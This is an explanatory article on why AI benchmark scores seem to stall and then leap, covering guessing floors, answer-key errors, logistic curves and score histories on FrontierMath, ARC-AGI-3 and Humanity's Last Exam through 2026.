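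Researchers can apply the same idea to the strongest models by giving them a few dozen attempts at each problem. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, 32 times and counted how many it had solved at least once.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once |
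|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Burnham estimated that GPT-5 would never get past 50%. As a check, he drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none. He points out that this check can't distinguish a zero chance from a small one. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, its success rate is 1 in 1,024. If all ten problems had been like that, all 1,000 attempts would still have failed 38% of the time.

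Burnham then pooled GPT-5's runs with 95 others by various models. Together they solved 57% of the problems. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the pool with web search, solved 14 problems that no other model did, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs. Burnham extrapolated the gains from further runs and estimated the limit for that generation of models at under 70%.

This estimate was about the models of October 2025, so later models don't refute it, but one of its assumptions turned out to be badly wrong. Burnham had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole benchmark, and that most of the flags were probably valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in those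 tiers and removed five. If a third of the problems had wrong stored answers, no model could have scored much above 67%, however many times it tried. That is close to the limit Burnham estimated, so his estimate probably reflected errors in the answer key as well as the models' abilities.

The number of problems already solved was also a poor guide to how soon models would solve the rest. In October 2025 Epoch AI counted nine Tier 4 problems that at least one model had solved. It later ran GPT-5.4 ten times, and that model alone solved 18 of the 48 problems (38%). GPT-5.5 then scored 72.5% on the corrected set, though the corrections must account for part of that gain.

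Repeated attempts don't work on multiple-choice tests, because with 32 tries a random guesser would get 99.9% of five-option questions right at least once. Comparing one model's single run with another's best of 32 can also create an artificial jump. Researchers who care about reliability instead measure how often a model succeeds every time, but this measure also has a floor. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, with 20 trials of each. The usual estimate of the chance of succeeding k times in a row is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. If k is 8, a model that succeeds twice in 20 trials and one that succeeds seven times both get zero.

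### Easier items

A third way to detect progress below the floor is to include easier tasks in the same test. AISI grades its short hacking challenges at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Results from the expert tasks alone would show a flat line and then a leap, but models were already improving on the easier levels during the flat stretch.

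AISI also puts its tasks on a common scale by estimating how long each would take a human expert. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that fails every long task still gets a meaningful result if the suite has enough short ones.

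This moves the floor but doesn't remove the ceiling. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its result had a very wide upper margin of error. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time.

Easier items also have to test the same ability as the hard ones. If someone adds 50 school algebra questions to 50 research problems, a model's score can go from 5% to 50% without the model getting any better at research mathematics. AISI warns that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for models, because models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly and easily complete some that people find hard.

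### The probability of the correct answer

Language models assign probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so researchers with access to those probabilities can check how likely the correct answer was, even when the model gave a different one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and a wrong option 10%, and its larger successor gives them 8% and 12%. Both models pick the wrong option and score zero on the question, but the correct answer is four times as likely under the larger model.

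Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how closely such probabilities follow the amount of computation used in training. They tested five families of small models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated the correlation separately for each question. On ARC Challenge, a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the correct answer out of everything the model could have written, but for only 40% when they used its probability relative to the other options offered. With accuracy, the correlation was weaker still.

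Accuracy on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. A larger model gives more probability to the correct answer, but it may also give more to a tempting wrong one, so the correct answer may still not become the most probable. The probability of the correct answer is therefore useful for detecting steady improvement, but it is a poor predictor of when the model will start to answer correctly.

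The method also works best for short, fixed answers. Hu and colleagues note that a problem may have many valid solutions, and that a model can write each one in several ways, so the probability of one particular text isn't the probability of success. This difficulty is greater for a model that reasons for thousands of words before it answers, because its chance of being right depends on all the lines of reasoning it might have taken.

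### Whether partial progress predicts full solutions

The main objection to all these methods is that progress on a partial measure needn't predict when models will solve whole tasks. Some researchers dispute claims of emergent abilities by replacing exact-match scoring with smoother metrics. Hu and colleagues raise this objection to that approach, arguing that people who run a test usually want to know whether the code works, and that a smoother metric doesn't explain a sudden rise in the number of working programs.

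When testers check for a dangerous ability by testing parts of a task, the same failures can support very different conclusions about the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which testers divide a dangerous task into ordered milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails ten times at each. The testers want to be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The forty failures support that claim for up to 169 attempts (each a single try at one milestone) if every failure would send the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent would keep the milestones it had already passed. Both figures assume that the agent would do no better in real use than from the prepared states, which the test doesn't check.

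This objection has two good replies. First, much of it doesn't apply to repeated attempts at whole tasks, which measure the success rate people care about. That rate is hard to measure only because it is low. Hu and colleagues' predictions show that such low rates can be used to forecast higher ones, at least for some tasks and over a small increase in model size. Second, a partial measure can be useful without predicting a date. No one could have predicted from AISI's step counts when a model would finish the network attack, but an average of 16 steps out of 32 was already strong evidence that models with no completions had some ability.

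## How steady improvement becomes a steep rise

A model can improve a great deal while its score stays near zero. Once the score leaves the floor, it usually climbs much faster, then slows again near the top. This can happen even when progress is steady, and a short formula shows why.

### The logistic formula

Ho and colleagues relate scores to ability with a logistic curve. A version that also allows for lucky guesses and faulty answer keys is:

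score = g + (u − g) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The guessing floor g is the score random answers would earn, and the ceiling u is the score a perfect model would earn. The slope a sets how strongly the score responds to ability. When C equals D, the score is halfway between g and u. When C is far below D, the exponential term is very large and the score stays close to g. When C is far above D, that term is close to zero and the score is close to u.

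On a benchmark with no guessing and no errors, g is 0 and u is 1. The log-odds of the score p are then exactly a(C − D), so they rise in a straight line with ability. The score itself doesn't. Its derivative with respect to C is a·exp(−a(C − D)) divided by the square of 1 + exp(−a(C − D)). Since p is 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))) and 1 − p is the rest, this simplifies to:

dp/dC = a·p(1 − p)

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0196 at 2%, so the same small gain in ability adds about 13 times as many points at 50% as at 2%. At 98% it adds as few points as at 2%, because the model already answers almost every item correctly.

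With a floor g and a ceiling u, a score s rises with ability at a rate of a(s − g)(u − s)/(u − g). On a multiple-choice test with five options, where g is 20%, the score rises fastest at 60%. Even there, a given gain in ability adds only four fifths as many points as it would at the midpoint of a test without guessing.

### Two years at a constant pace

Suppose the best model scores 1% on a new benchmark, and ability then rises by 0.4 log-odds every month for two years.

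| Month | Log-odds | Score | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.6 | 1% | |
| 6 | −2.2 | 10% | 9 points |
| 12 | 0.2 | 55% | 45 points |
| 18 | 2.6 | 93% | 38 points |
| 24 | 5.0 | 99% | 6 points |

Ability grows by 2.4 log-odds in every half-year, but the score rises five times as much in the second half-year as in the first. Someone who saw only the scores would probably report a breakthrough around the end of the first year and a stall at the end of the second.

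The pace in this example is realistic. In fourteen months, the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from 3 of 48 problems to 40 of 41, a gain of 6.4 in log-odds, or about 0.46 a month. The test changed during that period, as described earlier, and the average doesn't show that the pace was constant. But constant progress at that rate would have produced a rise of the same size.

The early part of the curve can mislead in the other direction. While p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the score grows in proportion to itself, which is exponential growth. In the example it grows tenfold in six months. Extending that trend would give 100% at month 12, but the score is then 55%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, raises a similar problem about the length of the tasks that models can complete. The start of a logistic curve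 looks very much like an exponential, so it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether the trend will level off until it begins to do so.

### Where the items lie

Ho and colleagues interpret the slope a as a sign of how much a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. To see why, suppose a model solves every item whose difficulty is below its ability and fails the rest, so its score is the number of items easier than that level. Suppose also that its ability rises by one unit a month, and that three benchmarks each have 100 items with difficulties between 0 and 20. The first has its items spread evenly over that range, the second has all of them between 9 and 11, and the third has 50 between 4 and 6 and 50 between 14 and 16.

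| Month | Even spread | One cluster | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 45% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 55% | 100% | 50% |
| 14 | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| 16 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The same models improve at the same pace, but their scores rise in a straight line on one benchmark, jump once on another, and jump twice on the third, with an eight-month plateau between the jumps.

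Real items don't have such sharp thresholds. As *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains, each item has its own S-shaped curve relating a model's ability to its chance of solving the item. The item's difficulty is the ability at which that chance is 50%, and its discrimination is how steeply the chance rises around that point. The benchmark's score is the average of these curves, so even 100 equally difficult items would produce a steep slope rather than a vertical jump. All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks can make the curves steeper.

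Benchmark items are often unevenly spread in difficulty. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of every item in 25 popular benchmarks from the results of models with a wide range of abilities, then rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. In ten of the benchmarks, item difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least 0.1 to be evenly spread. Scores on these benchmarks rise mostly when models improve at the difficulty levels where items are concentrated.

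Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model improves only within a band of difficulty no wider than the largest difficulty gap between neighbouring items, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect the improvement, however many times researchers rerun the benchmark. This matters less if ability is a single quantity, as Sun and colleagues assume when they estimate the difficulties. A better model then has a higher chance of solving each item, so some of the improvement shows up on the items on either side of the gap. To narrow the gaps, they rewrote existing items to fall inside them. Adding three such items per benchmark cut the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

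Benchmark makers can't easily avoid clusters by asking experts to rate the problems, because what is hard for people isn't always hard for models. Lizka points out that models don't move steadily up through FrontierMath's tiers, and many solve problems at different tiers at fairly similar rates. A benchmark whose human difficulty ratings are evenly spread could still have many items that depend on one skill, and those items would form a cluster for models.

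Filtering questions by difficulty can also create a cluster. Suppose experts write a pool of questions whose difficulties follow a logistic distribution. Current models solve exactly the easiest 80%, and the organisers keep only the other 20%. Scores start at zero, but the remaining questions are most concentrated just above the models' current level. Models that improve from solving 80% of the original pool to solving 90% will solve half of the filtered benchmark. At 0.4 log-odds a month, that takes two months, and scores start rising immediately.

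In the earlier filtered-pool example, the better model gained fewer points on the filtered set than on the full one, because the filter had removed most of the questions of medium difficulty. In the present example, every gain comes from questions the older models couldn't solve. A real filtered benchmark probably has both kinds of question, so its makers can't tell from the launch score whether scores will start rising at once or only after a long wait.

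### Release dates and record scores

Graphs of scores over time don't have a new model every month, so several months of progress can appear as one jump. In the two-year example, no single month adds more than 10 points. But if developers release models only at months 0, 8, 16 and 24, the scores are 1%, 20%, 86% and 99%, and the third model appears to gain 66 points. With the same underlying progress but releases at months 4, 12 and 20, the scores are 5%, 55% and 97%, and the largest jump is 50 points.

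Many graphs also plot only the best score so far. This line can't fall, and chance pushes it up. Suppose ten equally able models each have a 5% chance of solving each of 50 problems. The highest score among them will be about five problems on average, or 10%, which is twice the true rate. The record will therefore tend to rise as more companies submit models, even if no model is better than the last. After a lucky record, a model that is somewhat better may not appear on the graph.

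### A staircase of benchmarks

When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, researchers usually publish a harder one. Suppose the best model's ability rises by 0.4 log-odds a month, and researchers release benchmarks A, B and C eighteen months apart. Each is 7.2 log-odds harder than the one before, so the best model scores 1% on each benchmark on the day of its release.

| Month | Ability gained | A | B | C |
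|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | | |
| 6 | 2.4 | 10% | | |
| 12 | 4.8 | 55% | | |
| 18 | 7.2 | 93% | 1% | |
| 24 | 9.6 | 99% | 10% | |
| 30 | 12.0 | 100% | 55% | |
| 36 | 14.4 | 100% | 93% | 1% |
| 42 | 16.8 | 100% | 99% | 10% |
| 48 | 19.2 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| 54 | 21.6 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The scores form a staircase with a steep step every eighteen months. Someone who follows the newest benchmark would see three breakthroughs in four and a half years, and each new benchmark would seem to show that models were still at the bottom.

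Real benchmarks overlap less neatly, but the pattern is similar. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects the scores of 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. The best scores rose on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, and they passed 90% at different times on different tests.

The time between steps depends on the benchmark makers' choices as well as on the models. In the example, each benchmark is 7.2 log-odds harder than the last and models improve by 0.4 log-odds a month, so the steps come eighteen months apart. If each benchmark were only 3.6 log-odds harder, the steps would come every nine months, just as they would if progress had doubled in speed. For this reason, Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can be misleading, since nobody knows their slopes or relative difficulties in advance.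 Researchers can try to estimate both by fitting many benchmarks jointly.

The opposite mistake is to make the next benchmark too hard. If B were 12 log-odds harder than A, A would be at 99% by month 24, but B would not reach 1% until month 30. Both scores would rise by less than one point in those six months. Progress would seem to have stopped, although ability would rise by 2.4 log-odds, as in every other half-year.

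### Wrong answer keys and the ceiling

Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the ceiling u, so the curve flattens before it reaches 100%. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They judged 668 to be sound as written and corrected 1,143, some of which had errors only in the explanation that accompanies the answer. They couldn't settle the remaining 689.

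The team then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. They also reported separate scores for the questions whose wording or answer they had changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
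| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Each model's gain on the whole exam is about a quarter of its gain on the changed questions, which implies that those questions make up about a quarter of the text-only exam. A perfect model that got no credit for any of them would score about 74% on the original exam. If it matched the original key on those questions as often as Opus 4.6 did, it would score about 79%. The true ceiling could be higher, because some corrections only clarified the wording, or lower, because the 689 unsettled questions may contain more errors.

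The corrections may also favour models somewhat. Zhai and colleagues compared the answer key with the answers of several leading models to help find suspicious questions. This method is better at finding errors that wrongly lowered models' scores than errors that wrongly raised them. Models also proposed some of the repairs, though experts made the final decisions.

As with FrontierMath's errors, wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores the most. If a quarter of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 2% of the questions loses half a percentage point, and one that can solve 80% loses 20. Wrong keys also distort estimates of progress near the ceiling. Suppose the highest reachable score, u, is 75% and a model's score rises from 70% to 74%. As a share of u, its score rises from 93% to 99%, a gain of about 1.7 log-odds. Assuming a ceiling of 100% gives a gain of only 0.2.

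Knowing a benchmark's exact ceiling doesn't help distinguish models that have reached it. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports a simulation of a test becoming too easy for its takers. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 25%, the estimates became much worse at ranking the top fifth of test-takers, with the correlation falling from 0.55 to 0.28. A different statistical scale did no better, just as log-odds can't separate two scores of zero.

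Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how often benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical error expected for a test of that size, and is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the error. They rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Saturation affected 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age wasn't statistically significant.

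The index can be equally high when scores are near the ceiling and when they are near the floor. On a 400-question test, it is 0.93 whether the top five models score between 98% and 99% or between 1% and 2%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low case stagnation rather than saturation, but they say that the two are often difficult to separate in practice. The count also depends on how they estimate the statistical error. They treat a test of 400 questions as if it had only 20, the square root, so that very large tests don't dominate. With the full 400, the index would be 0.26 in both cases, which counts as low saturation. This choice hardly changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but it moved more than 80% of them into a different category. "Nearly half" is therefore much less secure than the finding that tests with more questions are less saturated.

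### How well the formula fits

The formula assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues cite Owen (2024) as evidence that they roughly do. Krakauer's results are weaker support. He fitted two S-shaped curves and a straight line to the best scores on five benchmarks, then compared the fits using a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. By this measure, an S-shaped curve was best on three benchmarks and the straight line on the other two, but each benchmark had only seven to ten data points. The S-shape was clearly better only on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best curve levels off at an impossible score of 104%.

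*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, has much more data. It covers 134 long tasks on which AI agents work for at least 12 hours, with scores at regular intervals. Its horizontal axis is hours within a single run rather than model releases or model size, so it is only an analogy for the other graphs. The curves for single tasks include long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and reversals. The average over all 134 tasks is smooth and fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of time almost perfectly. The fit improves steadily as more tasks are averaged.

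The same study compared the logistic with three other S-shaped curves. Their typical errors were between 0.39 and 0.40 points on a 100-point scale, with the logistic's slightly lower, while a straight line had an error of 0.72. The S-shape is therefore well supported for averages over many varied tasks, but the choice among S-shaped formulas is mostly a matter of convenience.

The assumption that a single number can represent ability is more doubtful. Krakauer found that one underlying factor explained 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks. He points out that this is partly automatic, because later models are better at everything than early ones. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but only 64% for those released since September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason at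 length. The 64% figure comes from just four models, so it is at most a hint that different abilities have started to diverge.

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, tested the assumption more directly. Recent gains have seemed to shift towards harder tasks, which some researchers took as a sign that newer models improve in a different way. But a single rising ability can produce the same shift. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 competitive programming problems, 66 models together solved 83% of the easy problems, 45% of the medium ones and 18% of the hard ones. If each group behaves like a single item, two equal steps of 1 log-odds have these effects:

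| Problems | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Medium | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| Hard | 18% | 37% | 62% |

The medium problems gain most in the first step and the hard ones in the second, although ability rises by the same amount in both steps. Meng and colleagues found that a model of this kind reproduced most of the apparent shift on METR's collection of tasks.

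Steady improvement did not explain all of the rise on LiveCodeBench's hard problems. Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then compared its predicted and actual results on the hard ones. Even under the most conservative assumption, models released since September 2024 beat the prediction by about 0.40 log-odds, which raised their success rate on hard problems from roughly 18% to 25%. That gain equals one month of progress in the two-year example. Meng and colleagues limit the claim to competitive programming. They chose LiveCodeBench because models write their answers there without a harness. On most tests of AI agents, newer models also have newer harnesses, so nobody can separate the two effects.

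Even if the formula is right, it is of little use for forecasting while a benchmark is still at its floor. Ho and colleagues report Owen's finding that forecasts are especially hard before the steep part of the curve. This is because the model's starting ability is so uncertain. If it has solved one of 50 problems, the confidence interval for its score is 0.05% to 10.6%, which spans about 5.5 log-odds. Even if ability were known to rise by exactly 0.4 log-odds a month, the score could take anywhere from five to nineteen months to reach 50%. If the model had solved 25 problems, that range would be only about three months wide.

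In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the pace and the slope. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits a logistic curve to the best scores to predict results on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The curve has a fixed floor of 0 and ceiling of 100%. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often fail have faulty tests, including some that reject working solutions. The real ceiling is then below 100%, and as scores flatten near it, the fitted curve would wrongly show progress slowing.

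Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates how difficult their newest benchmarks are. Those benchmarks have few high scores, so most of the data come from the flat part of the curve near the floor.

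## Three benchmarks from launch to high scores

By September 2026 the best models scored above 60% on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3, up from near zero. The rise took about five months on ARC-AGI-3 and about twenty on Humanity's Last Exam. Percentages can rise steeply even when log-odds grow at a constant rate, so log-odds growth is the better measure of pace on each benchmark. Measuring it requires care because the problem sets and harnesses changed as well as the models.

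### FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3

In November 2024 every leading model that Epoch AI tested solved under 2% of the original problems. A month later OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch AI had no part in that test and suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computation, or tested on a different selection of problems. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, several mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to most of it.

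Other early results were lower. In April 2025 Elliot Glazer, a mathematician who worked on the benchmark for Epoch AI, found that o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. On Epoch AI's 290 private problems, a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 10%, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 29% in October, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 38% in November. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50%. Teams of strong undergraduates and specialists, about 40 people in all, averaged 19% on 23 of these problems in a 2025 competition at MIT.

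OpenAI has all 290 problems and the solutions to 237 of them, which is a reason to be careful with its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest. Epoch AI says this difference isn't statistically significant, and on Tier 4 the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have.

### Tier 4

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, o4-mini solved 3 of the 48 scored problems and most leading models solved none. Grok 4 solved one, though technical errors interrupted its attempts at eight others.

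In October GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI called that lead statistically insignificant. Its staff had to run both systems by hand in the companies' web apps, which could search the web and execute code. In November Gemini 3 Pro solved nine (19%), even though it lost three problems to connection errors, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 18 (38%).

In May 2026, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues reported in *AI co-mathematician* that a Google DeepMind system had solved 23 problems (48%). The AI co-mathematician is an elaborate harness around standard Gemini models. One agent coordinates the project and gives parallel lines of work to other agents, which can search the literature, write code, or ask Gemini Deep Think for a proof. Reviewer agents check the results and send back work that contains mistakes.

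Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. Epoch AI's usual harness forces a model to answer after 660,000 tokens and cuts it off at a million, but the co-mathematician had no token limit, only a deadline of 48 hours per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, had scored 19%. The co-mathematician scored 48%, a rise of 1.4 in log-odds that came from the agents, their tools and the extra computation, without any new training.

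### The correction of June 2026

Early human reviews of FrontierMath had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied. The AI-assisted review in 2026 led Epoch AI to change or remove 42% of the problems. In the new version of Tier 4, up to twelve of the 41 scored problems have a corrected statement or answer.

Two systems have scores on both versions. The AI co-mathematician went from 48% to 75.6%, and GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5%. Digital Applied attributes GPT-5.5's gain to answers that the model "had right all along", but this is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of the original 48 problems. Its new score matches 29 out of 40 but no whole number out of 41, so one problem probably went unscored. To get from 17 to 29 through better marking alone, GPT-5.5 would have needed to solve all twelve corrected problems,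 although it had missed at least twelve of the 29 that needed no correction. The corrected problems may have been unusually easy, or the model may have done better when Epoch AI ran it again. Better marking could more easily explain the co-mathematician's gain from 23 problems to 31, which requires only eight of the twelve.

Other models have scores only on the corrected set. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, GPT-5.5 Pro 78% and Claude Opus 4.8 56%. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's result with Opus 4.5's score of under 10% in early 2026. The Opus 4.5 score almost certainly comes from the uncorrected set, so the comparison overstates the improvement, though it was still very large. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% in July, and Astra reached 97.6% in September.

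On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 both scored about 87% on the corrected problems. The old test could not have shown such a score, because only 172 of its 300 problems, or 57%, needed no change. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Burnham's pooled runs had solved the same share at least once by October 2025. The match may be a coincidence, and models sometimes earned points on faulty problems. But it suggests that the models of 2025, taken together, had solved nearly all the problems they could get credit for.

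### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper gives a best score of 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it published two scores for Astra.

Astra scored 62.7% on the neutral Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which includes features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (the text and game history it can still see as it plays). OpenAI reports the 99.9% score in its announcement and calls the benchmark saturated. The Japanese version adds that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

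The 62.7% score is the better one to compare with Opus 5's result because it comes closest to holding the software constant. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with software built to suit it, but no earlier model has a score with that software, so it can't be part of a trend.

### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

At launch in January 2025, the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam were just over 9%. OpenAI's o3-mini soon reached 13.4% on the text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 40% on those questions in Zhai and colleagues' tests. By September 2026, the best text-only score was 61.4%.

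Astra nearly finished Tier 4, but it ranked last on Humanity's Last Exam among the models OpenAI compared when it announced the model.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index of model performance with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version from the exam's original organisers. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Opus 5.5's lead over Astra comes entirely from the knowledge questions, on which it scored 58% and Astra 50%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning questions.

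Artificial Analysis runs each model once through the questions, without tools, and shows the image questions to models that accept images. The 68% does not continue the text-only series that ended at 61.4%. The organisers selected different questions, so comparing the two scores cannot establish whether a model improved.

### The records in log-odds

The table summarizes each record. The last column is the average monthly gain in log-odds since the previous row.

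| Date | Model | Items and harness | Score | Log-odds | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath Tiers 1–3** | | | | | |
| Nov 2024 | Best at launch | Original problems, early harness | under 2% | below −3.9 | |
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini | Original problems | about 20% | −1.4 | over 0.5 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 290 original problems, usual harness | 38% | −0.5 | 0.13 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Corrected problems | 87.7% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
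| **FrontierMath Tier 4** | | | | | |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 48 original problems, usual harness | 6.25% | −2.7 | |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 original problems, usual harness | 19% | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48 original problems, own harness, no token limit | 48% | −0.1 | 0.23 |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 41 corrected problems | 97.6% | 3.7 | 0.94 |
| **ARC-AGI-3** | | | | | |
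| Mar 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Foundation's test | 0.5% | −5.3 | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Foundation's test | 30.16% | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | | |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | Text-only questions | 13.4% | −1.9 | |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text-only questions | 40% | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Sept 2026 | Best model | Text-only questions | 61.4% | 0.5 | 0.09 |

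Percentage scores rose most sharply on ARC-AGI-3, from almost nothing to nearly two thirds in five months, but their log-odds grew at a roughly constant rate. Progress on Humanity's Last Exam seems to have slowed. Progress on both parts of FrontierMath seems to have sped up in 2026, and the pace on Tier 4 quadrupled after May. However, each of these readings has a weakness.

**FrontierMath.** The last step on each part of FrontierMath compares scores on the original problems with scores on the corrected ones, so it includes the effect of the correction. The highest achievable score on the original problems was also well below 100%. A rough adjustment is to score the earlier models only against the problems that needed no correction, which are 57% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 29 of the 48 problems in Tier 4. This assumes that models earned no credit on the faulty problems. The co-mathematician needs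 no adjustment because it has a score on the corrected set.

| Period | Gain per month as reported | Gain per month after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, April to November 2025 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Tiers 1–3, November 2025 to June 2026 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Tier 4, July to November 2025 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Tier 4, November 2025 to May 2026 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Tier 4, May to September 2026 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

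After the adjustment, the speed-up on Tiers 1 to 3 disappears. On Tier 4 the pace still doubles in the summer of 2026, but that doubling depends on two problems. Astra missed one of the 41. With two misses, the pace from May to September would have been 0.46, and with three, 0.35, about the same as before. If the 41 problems are a random sample of similar ones, a score of 40 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate from 87% to 99.9%. Astra's four-problem lead over Fable 5 isn't statistically significant, because two equally able models would differ by that much about 20% of the time.

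The co-mathematician's unlimited computation is probably not a bigger problem, since GPT-5.5 had done nearly as well on the corrected set a month earlier under the usual limits. If GPT-5.5 replaces the co-mathematician in the calculation, the pace is 0.35 a month before April 2026 and 0.54 after it, which is a smaller speed-up.

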